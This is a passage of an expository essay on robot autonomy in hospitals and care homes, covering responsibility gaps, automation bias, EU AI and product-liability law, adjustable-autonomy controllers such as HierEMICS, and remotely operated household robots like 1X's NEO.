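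Participants answered on a four-point scale, from refusing to harm the one person to accepting it for the sake of the others. They were generally more willing to accept the sacrifice when the collaboration was closer. Closeness explained 23% of the variation not explained by other effects, and whether the harm was death or injury explained 41%. But the two middle levels of closeness didn't differ overall, and people mostly refused the sacrifice in the story where a robot hands over components and threatens lives. The paper reports an effect size of 0.95 for the combined effect of closeness and severity of harm, which would be extremely large, but its test statistic implies about 0.095, so the figure is probably a misprint.

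Eich and colleagues suggest that people who work closely with a robot may shift responsibility to it or start to imitate its cold rationality, but they measured neither. They also used only one story for each combination, and the stories differed in other ways. In some, the robot's fault had no apparent cause, while in others it arose from the robot's work. Everyone read the stories in the same order, and most participants were students. The study shows that people's answers changed from story to story, but it provides very little evidence about who they thought was accountable.

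A hospital that lets a robot work alone relies on a nurse feeling accountable for the outcome, but the robot's autonomy seems to weaken that feeling. The share of errors she catches, which is part of the threshold for worthwhile supervision worked out earlier, would then fall as the robot takes on more. Kim and Hinds measured blame after an error, and Skitka and her co-authors measured checking before one, but none of these experiments followed the same people from a more autonomous robot to a weaker sense of accountability and then to missed errors.

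Cummings thinks design can make this worse. She calls an interface a "moral buffer" if it lets people distance themselves from what they are doing. She compares this effect to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where 70% of participants refused to go on giving electric shocks to a person they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight. Her main concern is weapons, and a nurse is much closer to her patients than a missile crew is to its target. But approving forty cups on a screen in the medicine room still puts a nurse further from her patients than handing over each cup at the bedside.

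### The responsibility gap

If the nurse doesn't feel responsible and the robot can't be, nobody may be responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this can happen even when everyone involved behaves well, with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Suppose the pill robot adjusts itself to the nurses' approvals and, after three months, has learned that patients with an irregular heartbeat nearly always get a blood thinner, a rule that nobody wrote and nobody knows exists.

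Matthias starts from an ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and had enough control to change it. The maker didn't know the rule, because the robot learned it on the ward. The nurse can't see the rule and couldn't change it even if she saw it. So it would be unjust to hold either responsible, although a patient has been harmed. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't fill.

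One reply to Matthias is that somebody decided to let the robot learn. A hospital that deploys a robot knowing it will change in unknown ways has taken a risk with its patients, and can answer for that decision even if it didn't foresee this particular bleed. It could also have frozen the software and tested each update. This reply seems right for most robots that anyone would now allow to handle medicines. Matthias's defenders can answer that the hospital may have tested the robot carefully and taken a reasonable risk, in which case nobody did wrong and the patient is still hurt. But the same is true of a rare side effect of an approved drug, and hospitals deal with those by explaining what happened, paying compensation and changing the prescription. They can assign accountability by role in advance, even if nobody is to blame.

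People may still want someone to punish. The philosopher John Danaher called this the retribution gap in 2016. The participants who argued with Robovie are a mild example. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) tested why people blame machines, using a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Their results supported their hypothesis that people blame such systems because they think the systems can have guilty states of mind, such as recklessness. The more sophisticated the system, the more blame moved to it from the human user. If a patient's family blames the robot in this way, the hospital may find it convenient to let them continue.

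Part of the supposed gap also closes once we know what the nurse did. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two ways people follow a machine into error. In weak automation bias, people don't look at readily available evidence that would contradict the machine. In strong automation bias, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski et al. think the weak kind is plausibly negligence. If the doctor's note was on the page in front of the nurse and she had time to read it, there is no gap, because she should have read it. But the hospital decided whether the note was "readily available" in the thirty seconds she had.

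### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about nearly the opposite problem, that the wrong person ends up responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human closest to an automated system can take the blame for events they had little control over, and so protect the system and the company behind it.

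In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors they listed included Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation.

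She did do something wrong, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had her spend hours at a time on a job that people are known to do badly, and only she faced criminal charges for doing it badly. The nurse who presses "yes" forty times is in a similar position. If her signature is the hospital's only safeguard against the robot's misreadings, it gives the hospital someone to blame but adds little safety.

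Elish's argument leaves open how much control a person needs before it is fair to blame them. It also doesn't justify excusing operators from all accountability, since a nurse who expects the hospital to take all the blame has less reason to check. The experiments on accountability suggest that the nurse should have to justify the decisions she actually makes, and that the hospital and the robot's maker should have to justify the rest.

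### Meaningful human control

One attempt to say how much control is enough comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* (Langman, Capicotto et al., 2021) describes the argument that these weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" even after deployment. The phrase was popular partly because it was vague. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

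One condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The doctor had a good reason to stop the blood thinner, but the robot didn't respond to it, so it failed to track. The other condition, tracing, requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one human who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. If the hospital's buyer thought the robot could read handwriting, the nurse didn't know whether it could, and the engineer didn't know that the hospital still used it, then tracing fails too.

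On this account, a person can have a finger on the button and still lack meaningful control, as the nurse did. A robot could also be under meaningful human control with nobody watching, if it reliably stopped at any handwritten mark on a chart because a pharmacist who understood its limits had insisted that it do so.

The tracking and tracing conditions are better for finding faults than for dividing responsibility. People's reasons conflict, and a robot that tracks the manager's wish to finish the round by eight o'clock may not track the pharmacist's wish to go slowly. Tracing is satisfied if one person understands the system, and that person might be an engineer on another continent who has never heard of the ward. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, and neither sets a threshold at which control becomes meaningful. A hospital could still use them before buying a robot,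 by asking the supplier which changes to a chart the robot will miss and recording which staff know this.

The engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods had similarly placed the duty on the people who deploy robots, in their alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which made robots responsible for human safety. Langman and colleagues quote their rule that a human may not deploy a robot unless the whole "human–robot work system" meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The work system here includes the charts, the number of cups and the twenty minutes.

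### Grades of autonomy in surgery and clinical care

Surgeons have had to share decisions with robots for longer than nurses have. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of robot autonomy from 0 to 5 in *Science Robotics*, and much of the field now uses it.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | Makes every decision and every movement |
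| 1. Robot assistance | Steadies or guides an instrument | Keeps continuous control |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and can stop it |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Draws up plans and carries one out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions and acts on them | Supervises |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Isn't needed |

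The important change in accountability comes between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, the surgeon has agreed to the plan and can explain why, but at level 4 the surgeon has to answer for a decision that somebody else's machine made. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a robot at the top of the scale would be practising medicine, while the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, not medical practice. The problem is some way off. A 2024 review by Audrey Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023, of which 86% were at level 1, 6% were at level 3, and none was higher.

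A single number for each level still ties the robot's ability to the surgeon's role, as though one always determined the other. The rubric in the 2026 review *Toward Autonomous Clinics* lists them in separate columns for each of its four levels:

- Low autonomy: the human has continuous control, and the robot steadies, filters or displays.
- Assistant autonomy: the human approves each recommendation or movement, and the robot guides or warns.
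- Task-based autonomy: the human sets the goal and supervises, and the robot senses, plans and acts within a fixed boundary, stopping if its confidence is low.
- High autonomy: the human authorises a policy and reviews the exceptions, and the robot runs a process with many steps.

The pill robot is technically able to work at the third level, since it can read, choose and fill a cup. The hospital has put it at the second, where the nurse approves each choice. The two columns together show this difference, and show that the arrangement depends entirely on how well the nurse checks each choice before approving it.

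At the highest level of autonomy, nobody approves individual actions, so whoever authorised the policy has to answer for a bad one. The review's examples are taking patients' histories, sorting patients by urgency, and long-term monitoring by companion robots. These tasks involve little physical contact, but a patient could die in the waiting room if a robot sorts their heart attack as "not urgent". The rubric would be safer with a column for the harm an error could do.

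The surgical examples in *Toward Autonomous Clinics* are more cautious. In experiments on pigs, a robot called STAR stitched intestines together more consistently than surgeons did by hand, while a surgeon confirmed the plan and could intervene. In another study, a robot automatically repaired the aortas of four patients, all successfully, and the surgeon decided in advance at what point to take over. Four patients are too few to show that the method is safe, but setting the takeover point beforehand makes the surgeon answerable for a specific decision. The paper also calls for hospitals to record who started a task, who approved its escalation, who stepped in and who remained accountable for the final decision. It adds less visible duties, such as approving software updates and explaining the remaining risk to patients. In the blood thinner case, such a record would at least show whether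 anyone had been responsible for checking that the robot could read the charts.

### What EU law requires

The European Union spreads these duties over several laws. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Beer, Fisk and Rogers recommended similar considerations, but the Act uses them differently. It requires more oversight as risk and autonomy increase, without limiting how autonomous a risky system may be. It therefore relies heavily on the assumption that oversight works.

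Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Awareness is probably the weakest of these safeguards, because Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. The results from two-person crews are a reason to make sure that the second person does work separately.

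Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time isn't on the list, though a court could decide that "support" includes it.

None of this binds the hospital yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. A robot that chooses medicines would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

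The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers robots as physical machines, so it overlaps with the safety standards described earlier. Its rules for machines that move about by themselves are unusually concrete. If such a machine needs a supervisor, that person must be able to get information from it remotely, and the machine must alert them to dangers that require them to step in. It must not run when the supervisory function is off. A machine whose behaviour develops as it learns must stay within its defined task and space, and must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. Its safety software must record data about its decisions, which the maker keeps for a year so that authorities can check them, but the rule gives a patient's family no right to those records.

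Patients have a better chance under the new Product Liability Directive. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the maker was careless. If her case is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A maker can't avoid liability by showing that the robot learned the harmful behaviour after the sale if the maker still controlled its software.

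The directive also limits how far the maker can shift blame to the nurse. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm, the maker still owes the patient full compensation and can't reduce it by pointing out that the nurse pressed "yes". National law may then let the maker recover some of the money from the hospital. National law also governs whether the hospital or the nurse was negligent, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on fault and AI.

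After the accident, the hospital might want to retrain the robot on its own handwritten charts. It should ask the maker to do this. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and puts it back into service counts as its manufacturer, and would be liable if the robot missed another note.

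## Changing the level of autonomy during a task

Conditions often change while a robot is delivering drinks in a care home, so one fixed level of autonomy may not suit the whole round. Halfway through, a doctor may decide that the resident in room 12 needs thickened drinks, so a glass of water that was harmless earlier could now choke her. The nurse watching the robot may have to run to someone who has fallen. Or the robot may lose its radio link behind a lift shaft while the nurse is steering it.

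These events call for different changes. The new diet is a reason to have a person check the delivery. The fall is a reason to leave more to the robot, because the nurse can't attend to both the fall and the delivery. When the link drops, the robot has to carry on alone or stop, regardless of the level of autonomy the home would have preferred.

The right level of autonomy can also change over years. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps older adults with their medicines. Some users need only a spoken reminder, while a user with dementia may need the robot to move around the house and do much more. A person who starts out needing only reminders can later need this additional help.

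Changing the level of autonomy might also keep people alert. Beer and colleagues imagine someone steering a robot through a home to fetch an object. If the rooms are cluttered and the person is struggling, the robot could take over the job of avoiding obstacles. If the person has little to do, it could hand that job back, which might reduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Who may change the level

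Adjustable autonomy is any arrangement in which the robot's level of autonomy changes while it works. The arrangements differ mainly in who can start a change. Beer and colleagues use Scerbo's 2001 distinction between adaptable automation, in which the user changes the level, and adaptive automation, in which the system may also change it. For example, a robot is adaptable if only the nurse operating it can switch it to manual steering and back, and adaptive if it can also take over the steering when she is about to hit a bed. HRI researchers call the adaptive arrangement mixed initiative.

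Other researchers use these words differently. Of the 42 papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, 30 defined their terms, using six between them. Some treated "adaptive" and "adjustable" as synonyms, while others reserved "adaptive" for systems in which only the machine changes the level. A care home whose supplier offers "adaptive autonomy" should therefore ask who can start a change and who can refuse one.

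The power to start a change in autonomy is separate from the power to refuse one. In one design that Reinmund and colleagues describe, the robot estimates how likely it is to reach its goal and requests a change if the estimate is low, but the operator can refuse. In another, a learning algorithm assigns each task to the robot or the operator, depending on which it predicts will do the task more efficiently. This spares the operator a decision, but it works only if the operator is available and paying attention when assigned a task. There is some evidence for letting both the operator and the robot start changes. In a simulated navigation task, Chiou and colleagues found that this mixed-initiative approach improved performance and reduced the operator's workload, compared with a system in which only the operator could change the level of autonomy.

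### What sets off a change

Reinmund and colleagues sort the triggers for a change into four kinds. On a medicine round they might look like this:

- Task: the robot has finished driving and is about to hand over pills, a step for which the home requires a person.
- Operator: an eye tracker or a wristband sensor suggests that the nurse is overloaded.
- System: the robot is moving more slowly than it should, or one of its sensors has failed.
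- Environment: the corridor has filled up with wheelchairs.

Operator triggers seem the hardest to get right. A fast pulse may mean the nurse has too much to do, or just that she has climbed the stairs. The sensors also collect personal data about her all day, which she may reasonably object to.

Task triggers suit criticality best, because a home can grade the subtasks beforehand. In a system called Assigned Responsibility, the designers give each segment of a task its own level of autonomy before work begins, and the robot changes level as it passes from one segment to the next. The nurse then knows in advance when the robot will need her. But a plan made in advance doesn't account for later changes, such as a doctor changing a resident's diet. Systems that decide everything during the task can respond to such changes, but their behaviour is harder to foresee. As a compromise, some of the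 reviewed systems set a level for each segment and let the operator change it during the work. For pill delivery, the home could let the nurse change the level for driving but not for recognising the resident.

### Critical decisions and the robot's limits

A decision can pass from a robot to a person for two different reasons. *Adjustable autonomy challenges in personal assistant agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2004), which is about software that acts on people's behalf, treats adjustable autonomy as the choice of whether the software, its user or another piece of software should make a decision at a key moment. It distinguishes user-based from agent-based autonomy. As Beer and colleagues explain it, in the user-based form a human takes control because the decision is highly critical. In the agent-based form the machine hands over control because it can't do the job or is too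 uncertain about what to do.

The two reasons for handing over control often don't apply to the same task, because a hard task needn't be critical. A robot that handed over control only when it reached the limits of its ability would dispense heart medicine without calling anyone whenever the label seemed clear, even if it had misread the label. If it handed over only critical decisions, it might tear a fitted sheet it couldn't fold because it would never call anyone for help.

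The home can write the user-based rule down in advance because it depends on the task. The agent-based rule depends on the robot recognising its own limits, and how well a robot can estimate its uncertainty is a separate problem. But the user-based rule applies the familiar argument for less autonomy in critical tasks from moment to moment, and it has the same weakness. It only helps if the person decides better than the robot would, and the person now has to decide at short notice.

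Sometimes the robot knows more than the human directing it. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes a rescue scenario in which only the robots can detect a gas leak. A human tells a robot to go to one building, but the robot has measured gas in another that could explode and kill everybody. Choosing which building to send the robot to is the most critical decision in the scenario, and the human has to make it without the gas reading.

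Li and Zhang define a robot's autonomy level as 1 minus the probability that it follows an instruction that conflicts with its own reasoning. A robot that obeys 80% of such instructions has a level of 0.2. Their robot estimates how much the human trusts it from the pattern and timing of the commands they exchange, and takes this estimate into account when adjusting its level. In their user study, task performance and people's acceptance of the robot were both better than with a version that ignored trust.

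Adjusting a robot's autonomy according to trust is risky, however, because a person who trusts the robot too much would be overruled more often. Li and Zhang's scenario also includes a simpler remedy, in which the robot reports what it has measured and asks the human to decide again. A care robot that detects a harmful interaction between two medicines should likewise report it when handing the decision to a human.

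### Conflict for control

When both the operator and the software can change the level of autonomy, they can repeatedly override each other. Suppose an operator takes the joystick and stops the robot to look behind a collapsed wall. The software detects that the robot is no longer making progress, treats this as bad driving and switches to autonomy. The operator switches back, but the robot still isn't moving, so the software takes over again. Panagopoulos and colleagues call this conflict for control, and they built a system to reduce it.

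The starting point was an earlier controller called EMICS, which compares the robot's actual speed with the speed a planning program calculates is needed to reach the goal. If the gap is large, EMICS switches control from the operator to the robot, or the reverse. This assumes that both will accept the switch and that whichever receives control will do better. Both assumptions fail when the operator has stopped on purpose.

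The new controller, HierEMICS, also uses information about the operator. It works in four steps:

1. A webcam films the operator's head, and software estimates which way it is turned. An operator who isn't facing the control screen counts as unavailable.
2. A second program estimates where the operator is trying to go, from the robot's distance and angle to each possible destination. Together with what the software knows about the area, this tells it whether the operator is exploring something of interest.
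3. An expert ranks these kinds of information by criticality, using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Safe operation comes first, so attention ranks highest. Intent comes next, because it helps to avoid conflicts.
4. The controller goes through seven rules in order, and the first one that applies takes priority.

| Rule | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator is unavailable and the robot is driving itself | The robot keeps control |
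| 2 | The operator is unavailable, in teleoperation, and the robot is moving | The robot takes over |
| 3 | The operator is unavailable, in teleoperation, and not exploring | The robot takes over |
| 4 | The operator is exploring in teleoperation | The operator keeps control |
| 5 | The error is small or medium | No change |
| 6 | The error is large and the robot isn't reversing | Control passes to the other side |
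| 7 | The error is large and the robot is reversing | No change |

The first three rules don't apply to the operator at the collapsed wall, because the operator is looking at the screen. Rule 4 applies and leaves the operator in control, even though the error is large enough that EMICS would have taken control away. An operator who parks the robot beside the wall and looks down at notes also keeps control, because the robot is standing still and the software has registered that the operator is exploring.

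Rule 1 prevents the software from handing a robot to someone who is looking elsewhere. But it also means that a robot that gets stuck while driving itself keeps control until the operator looks back, and none of the seven rules triggers an alert. The operator in a disaster simulation soon looks back, but a nurse might be at the other end of the building, so a care home would need to add an alarm.

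Thirteen people tried both controllers in a simulated disaster site, and about half started with each one. They had to steer or send the robot through two areas and identify five points of interest. At times they also had to rotate three-dimensional shapes in their heads, which kept them as busy as a real operator might be.

| Average per run | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
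| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Conflicts reported by the participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| Changes of level, in total | 28.15 | 16.38 |
| Changes of level started by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| Time to finish | 283 s | 272 s |
| Workload score | 43.66 | 40.00 |

The differences in time and workload were not statistically significant. Panagopoulos and colleagues report that all the other differences were, but they print p = 0.23 for collisions, which would not be significant. Their test statistic for collisions, Z = -2.266, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023, so the printed figure almost certainly has a misplaced decimal point.

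The averages imply about 16 collisions in total with EMICS and three with HierEMICS. Ten of the 13 participants had no collisions with HierEMICS, compared with five with EMICS. Control also switched often, about every ten seconds with EMICS and every 17 seconds with HierEMICS. Participants initiated well over half of the switches in both conditions, so better software can remove only some of them.

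These results are good evidence that software should know what the operator is doing before it takes over. They can't show whether attention or intent mattered more, because HierEMICS added both at once. The participants were 27 on average and drove a simulated robot, which is common in this field. Of the 28 experiments that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, half took place in virtual environments, 11 used students, and five used members of the research team.

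HierEMICS ranks information about the operator by criticality. Every participant did the same job with the same stakes, so the study did not test whether more critical tasks need less robot autonomy. If anything, its most critical rules suggest the opposite, because rules 2 and 3 give the robot more autonomy when the operator's attention lapses.

Panagopoulos and colleagues mention two other ways to stop conflicts over control. In a scheme by Owan and colleagues, control passes from one side to the other only if the other side agrees. In another scheme, the human and the software negotiate and make concessions over time. Requiring consent would have protected the operator at the wall, but it would be less useful on a ward, because a nurse who has left the room can't give it.

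### The time and attention a handover takes

If a nurse needs thirty seconds to understand the situation when she takes over from a moving robot, the Charité robot will travel about 12 metres in that time at its top speed, and the faster robot that carries infusions will travel 60. A robot in a corridor should therefore stop before it hands over control, unless stopping there is dangerous.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, criticised earlier systems for making rigid, one-time transfers of control and ignoring how delays affect the rest of the team. They proposed a planned sequence in which the machine can pass control back and forth and change its arrangements with others. Suppose the pill robot isn't sure whether a resident should take a tablet before breakfast. It asks her nurse. If the nurse hasn't answered after two minutes, it tells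 the kitchen to hold the resident's breakfast and asks a second nurse. If nobody answers after five more minutes, it locks the tablet away and reports a missed dose. A robot that could only ask and wait would hold up the rest of its round until the nurse answered.

The demands on one person grow when several robots share an operator. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, developed a system in which one operator supervises a team of robots and can change the level of any one of them, or of all of them together. It has three levels:

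- Mission: the robots choose which objectives to pursue and tell one another their plans.
- Task: a robot carries out a particular job by itself, and the operator can redirect it or rule out certain actions.
- Driver: the operator moves the robot directly, although its software may still prevent it from walking into an obstacle.

Only the operator changes the level of autonomy, so the software does not take control from the operator. But the operator has to notice when a change is needed.

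The researchers tried MOSAIC in a Swiss quarry in February, as a rehearsal for prospecting on the moon. They had prepared five robots, but water damage had disabled one earlier in the campaign. In the final mission, which lasted 40 minutes, the team completed 82.3% of its tasks. The "autonomy ratio" was 86%, but the operator was still busy for 78.2% of the mission: 31.4% on teleoperation, 27.3% on monitoring and 19.5% on troubleshooting.

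Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The autonomy ratio compares the time spent on teleoperation and troubleshooting with the time the robots worked or planned by themselves, and it leaves out monitoring. The burden also adds up across robots. The four working robots needed unplanned manual control for an average of 8.45% of the mission each, or about a third of the single operator's time in total. In a care home, four robots that each needed help from the same nurse for five minutes an hour would take up 20 minutes of her hour, not counting monitoring.

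The need for help was also uneven. One robot needed manual control for 0.1% of the mission. Another needed it for 17%, because a software and network fault kept it from running its autonomous program. The robot with the water damage was the one that detected rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark targets by hand. A home that staffs for an average day will be short of people when a robot breaks down.

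The researchers counted the robots as contributing nothing to the mission for 52% of the time. This figure is too high because one robot's software recorded it as planning while it was working. Excluding that robot, the figure was 37.8%. The researchers did not compare the team with robots kept at one level of autonomy throughout, so the test shows that one person can run such a team but not how much changing the level helped.

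### Remote operators of household robots

Some household robots already pass work to a remote operator. The best known is NEO, a humanoid made by 1X. When NEO launched in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that owners would book cleaning sessions in an app and list the chores, which an operator would then carry out through the robot. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes this as "Expert Mode", in which the operators wear virtual-reality headsets. According to DroneXL (2025), 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that operators would do much of the work at first.

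NEO still seems to work this way a year later. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, July 2026) describes 1X's business model as using AI for some tasks and remote operators for the rest. According to a WIRED interview that 钟 cites, engineers had programmed some movements in 1X's latest demonstration video in advance or controlled them remotely. By late October, NEO was on sale for $20,000 and an operator in a headset controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

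In the terms used above, NEO is adaptable, because the owner decides in advance, chore by chore, when an operator may take over. Operators nearly always take over because a chore is too hard for the robot, not because it is dangerous. They do the laundry, for example, because folding is hard, although a badly folded shirt harms nobody. 1X excludes the more dangerous chores altogether. Børnich said that NEO can't pick up things that are hot, sharp or too heavy.

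Booked operator sessions work well enough for chores that can wait, but poorly for a problem that comes up halfway through a chore, such as a glass that breaks at three in the afternoon when the operator is due at six.

The operator also raises a privacy problem that a nurse down the corridor doesn't. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, a 1X employee can see and hear what goes on in the home during a session. Owners can declare rooms off limits and have the software blur people's faces. But Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, where NEO works better the more data its owner gives up. An operator who can't see a resident's face would find it harder to notice that she is choking, or to tell whether she is the right person for the pills.

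The Robot Report has suggested placing fleets of remotely operated humanoids in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities, with the operators miles away. It also argued that 1X should be open about when a person is in control. In a care home, this would be a safety measure as well as a courtesy, because how a nurse can stop the robot depends on who is controlling it. If the robot is acting autonomously, she has to rely on its sensors and software. If someone is operating it remotely, she can speak to that person, but their video may be delayed by a second.

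People easily lose track of which parts of a task are automated, even with simpler machines. Beer and colleagues cite a study of automated healthcare devices in which users' confusion about this was a major problem. In another experiment, with a simulated mine-disposal robot, icons and tones signaled when the level of autonomy changed. They improved performance but didn't remove all the gaps in the operator's awareness. A tone at the moment of the switch may come too late, since the operator becomes responsible for the robot at that same moment. Beer and colleagues recommend informing people before the level changes. For example, a nurse could get a message that the robot will need her at room 12 in two minutes, which leaves her time to finish what she is doing and read the resident's chart.

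## Robots that work among people who are not their operators

A nurse who is due to take over a care robot can get a message two minutes beforehand. Most of the people the robot meets in a day, such as a resident coming down the corridor with a walking frame, get no message because nobody expects them to take over.

### What makes a robot socially embedded

Roboticists first sorted social robots by how much social ability they have. In 2003 Cynthia Breazeal described four classes. A socially evocative robot, such as a toy, only encourages people to treat it as if it were alive. A robot with a social interface, such as a museum guide, communicates through speech, gestures and other human cues. A socially receptive robot can also learn from people, for example by imitating them, but doesn't seek them out. A sociable robot approaches people to pursue its own social goals.

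Terrence Fong, Illah Nourbakhsh and Kerstin Dautenhahn added three more classes in the same year. Socially situated robots perceive the people around them and can tell them apart from objects. Socially embedded robots also interact with those people and have at least some grasp of social conventions such as taking turns to speak. Socially intelligent robots imitate human social thinking more deeply.

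By that definition the Charité robot is hardly embedded, since it can ring its bell and repeat a message without understanding conversation. But a ward that used it every day would have to keep the corridor clear, find time to load the bottles and get used to the bell. For a care home, it is more useful to call a robot socially embedded if it works among people, including people who do not operate it, and affects their routines. A robot needs no social skill to fit this description. Lack of skill may even increase its effect, because a robot that can't tell that two people are talking will drive between them.

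### Operators, supervisors, team-mates and bystanders

The computer scientist Jean Scholtz set out the roles that people can have around a robot, also in 2003. Besides the mechanic, who repairs it, there are four:

| Role | In the care home | What the person can do | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The nurse who steers the robot round a laundry cart | Control its movements | What its sensors detect and how it responds to the controls |
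| Supervisor | The manager who plans the rounds | Change its goals and plans | Whether the round is going as planned |
| Team-mate | The carer who hands out the drinks it carries | Ask it for help within the shared job | What it is doing and what it will do next |
| Bystander | A visitor in the corridor | Get out of its way, or stand in it | Where it is about to go |

People move between these roles. The nurse who operates one robot is a bystander when she meets another on a different floor. The resident who gets the water doesn't fit the table well. She can refuse the glass, which a visitor can't do, but she doesn't control the robot, and she could choke if it brings the wrong drink.

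Bystanders are a difficult case for any scheme that divides work between an operator and a robot. Beer and colleagues noted that service robots may have to deal with people who have little or no formal training. A bystander also has no way to control the robot except with her own body. Scholtz pointed out that someone can stop a robot by stepping in front of it, but this works only if the robot detects her, and it exposes her to a risk that a stop button would avoid.

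Changing a robot's level of autonomy may not help a bystander. She meets the same 133 kg machine whether it is at level 2 or level 10 in LORA, and nobody has asked her about it. A human operator protects her only if he is looking at her, and he may be looking at something else, such as the room number on the next door.

### Whose harm the grade counts

Yanco and Drury defined criticality by the "negative effects" of a problem without specifying who suffers them, so raters can easily count only the person the errand is for. A care home might rate a water delivery as low in criticality because the resident in room 12 swallows normally, and forget the residents the robot passes on the way. The risk graph for machine controls is broader because it covers anyone in the danger zone, but it covers only physical injury. It excludes the loss of privacy for the man in room 9, who ordered nothing but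 whose open door is in view of the robot's camera.

The home's incentives are also a problem, because it pays the cost *c* in the threshold for worthwhile supervision, while much of the loss *L* falls on other people. A home that counts only its own losses will therefore supervise too little. Liability for injuries corrects some of this, but a resident is unlikely to sue over staying in her room all morning to avoid the robot.

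Deciding who may set the grade is harder in a shared building. Suppose the owner of one flat in a retirement block buys a robot to fetch parcels from the lobby. She can reasonably decide what counts as serious harm inside her flat, but her neighbours have to share the lift with the robot. If they vote, forty people who can step out of its way may outvote the one who can't, even though that person is most at risk.

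Grading the errand and the journey separately might be fairer. Whoever is responsible for the errand would grade it. The journey's grade would depend on the person least able to avoid the robot, and that person or a representative would take part in setting it. One anxious neighbour could not ban the robot this way, because she would establish only how bad a collision would be. The building could still let the robot run slowly, or while she is out.

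Authority to give orders needs a similar split. One hospitality worker interviewed for *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* wanted a robot to recognize who can give it an answer and who can't. A care home could let anyone tell the robot to stop but let only staff tell it to start again.

### What people accept

Acceptance can mean a favourable attitude to a robot, an intention to use it, or actual use. Beer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody had yet tested how users' acceptance varies with a robot's level of autonomy. The best-known model of technology acceptance predicts acceptance from how useful and easy to use people think the technology is. Those predictors make sense for a nurse using an app, but a visitor in the corridor may get no use from the robot and has nothing to operate.

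In 2011 Tracy Mitzner and colleagues used questionnaires and group interviews to ask 21 Americans aged 65 to 93 about help from a home robot. The participants were more willing to have a robot deliver their medication than to have it decide which medication they should take. In 2013 Akanksha Prakash and colleagues had a mobile robot hand medication to 12 people aged 68 to 79 and then interviewed them. These participants preferred a robot to a human for reminders, but preferred a human for deciding what to take and for administering it.

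Beer, Fisk and Rogers used the same division in their medication example, and some hospital systems use it too. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review, describes a robot called WDBOT that collects the medicines nurses have ordered and takes them round with a nurse, who checks each one and confirms it on a tablet computer. The designers chose this arrangement for safety, so it isn't further evidence of what patients want.

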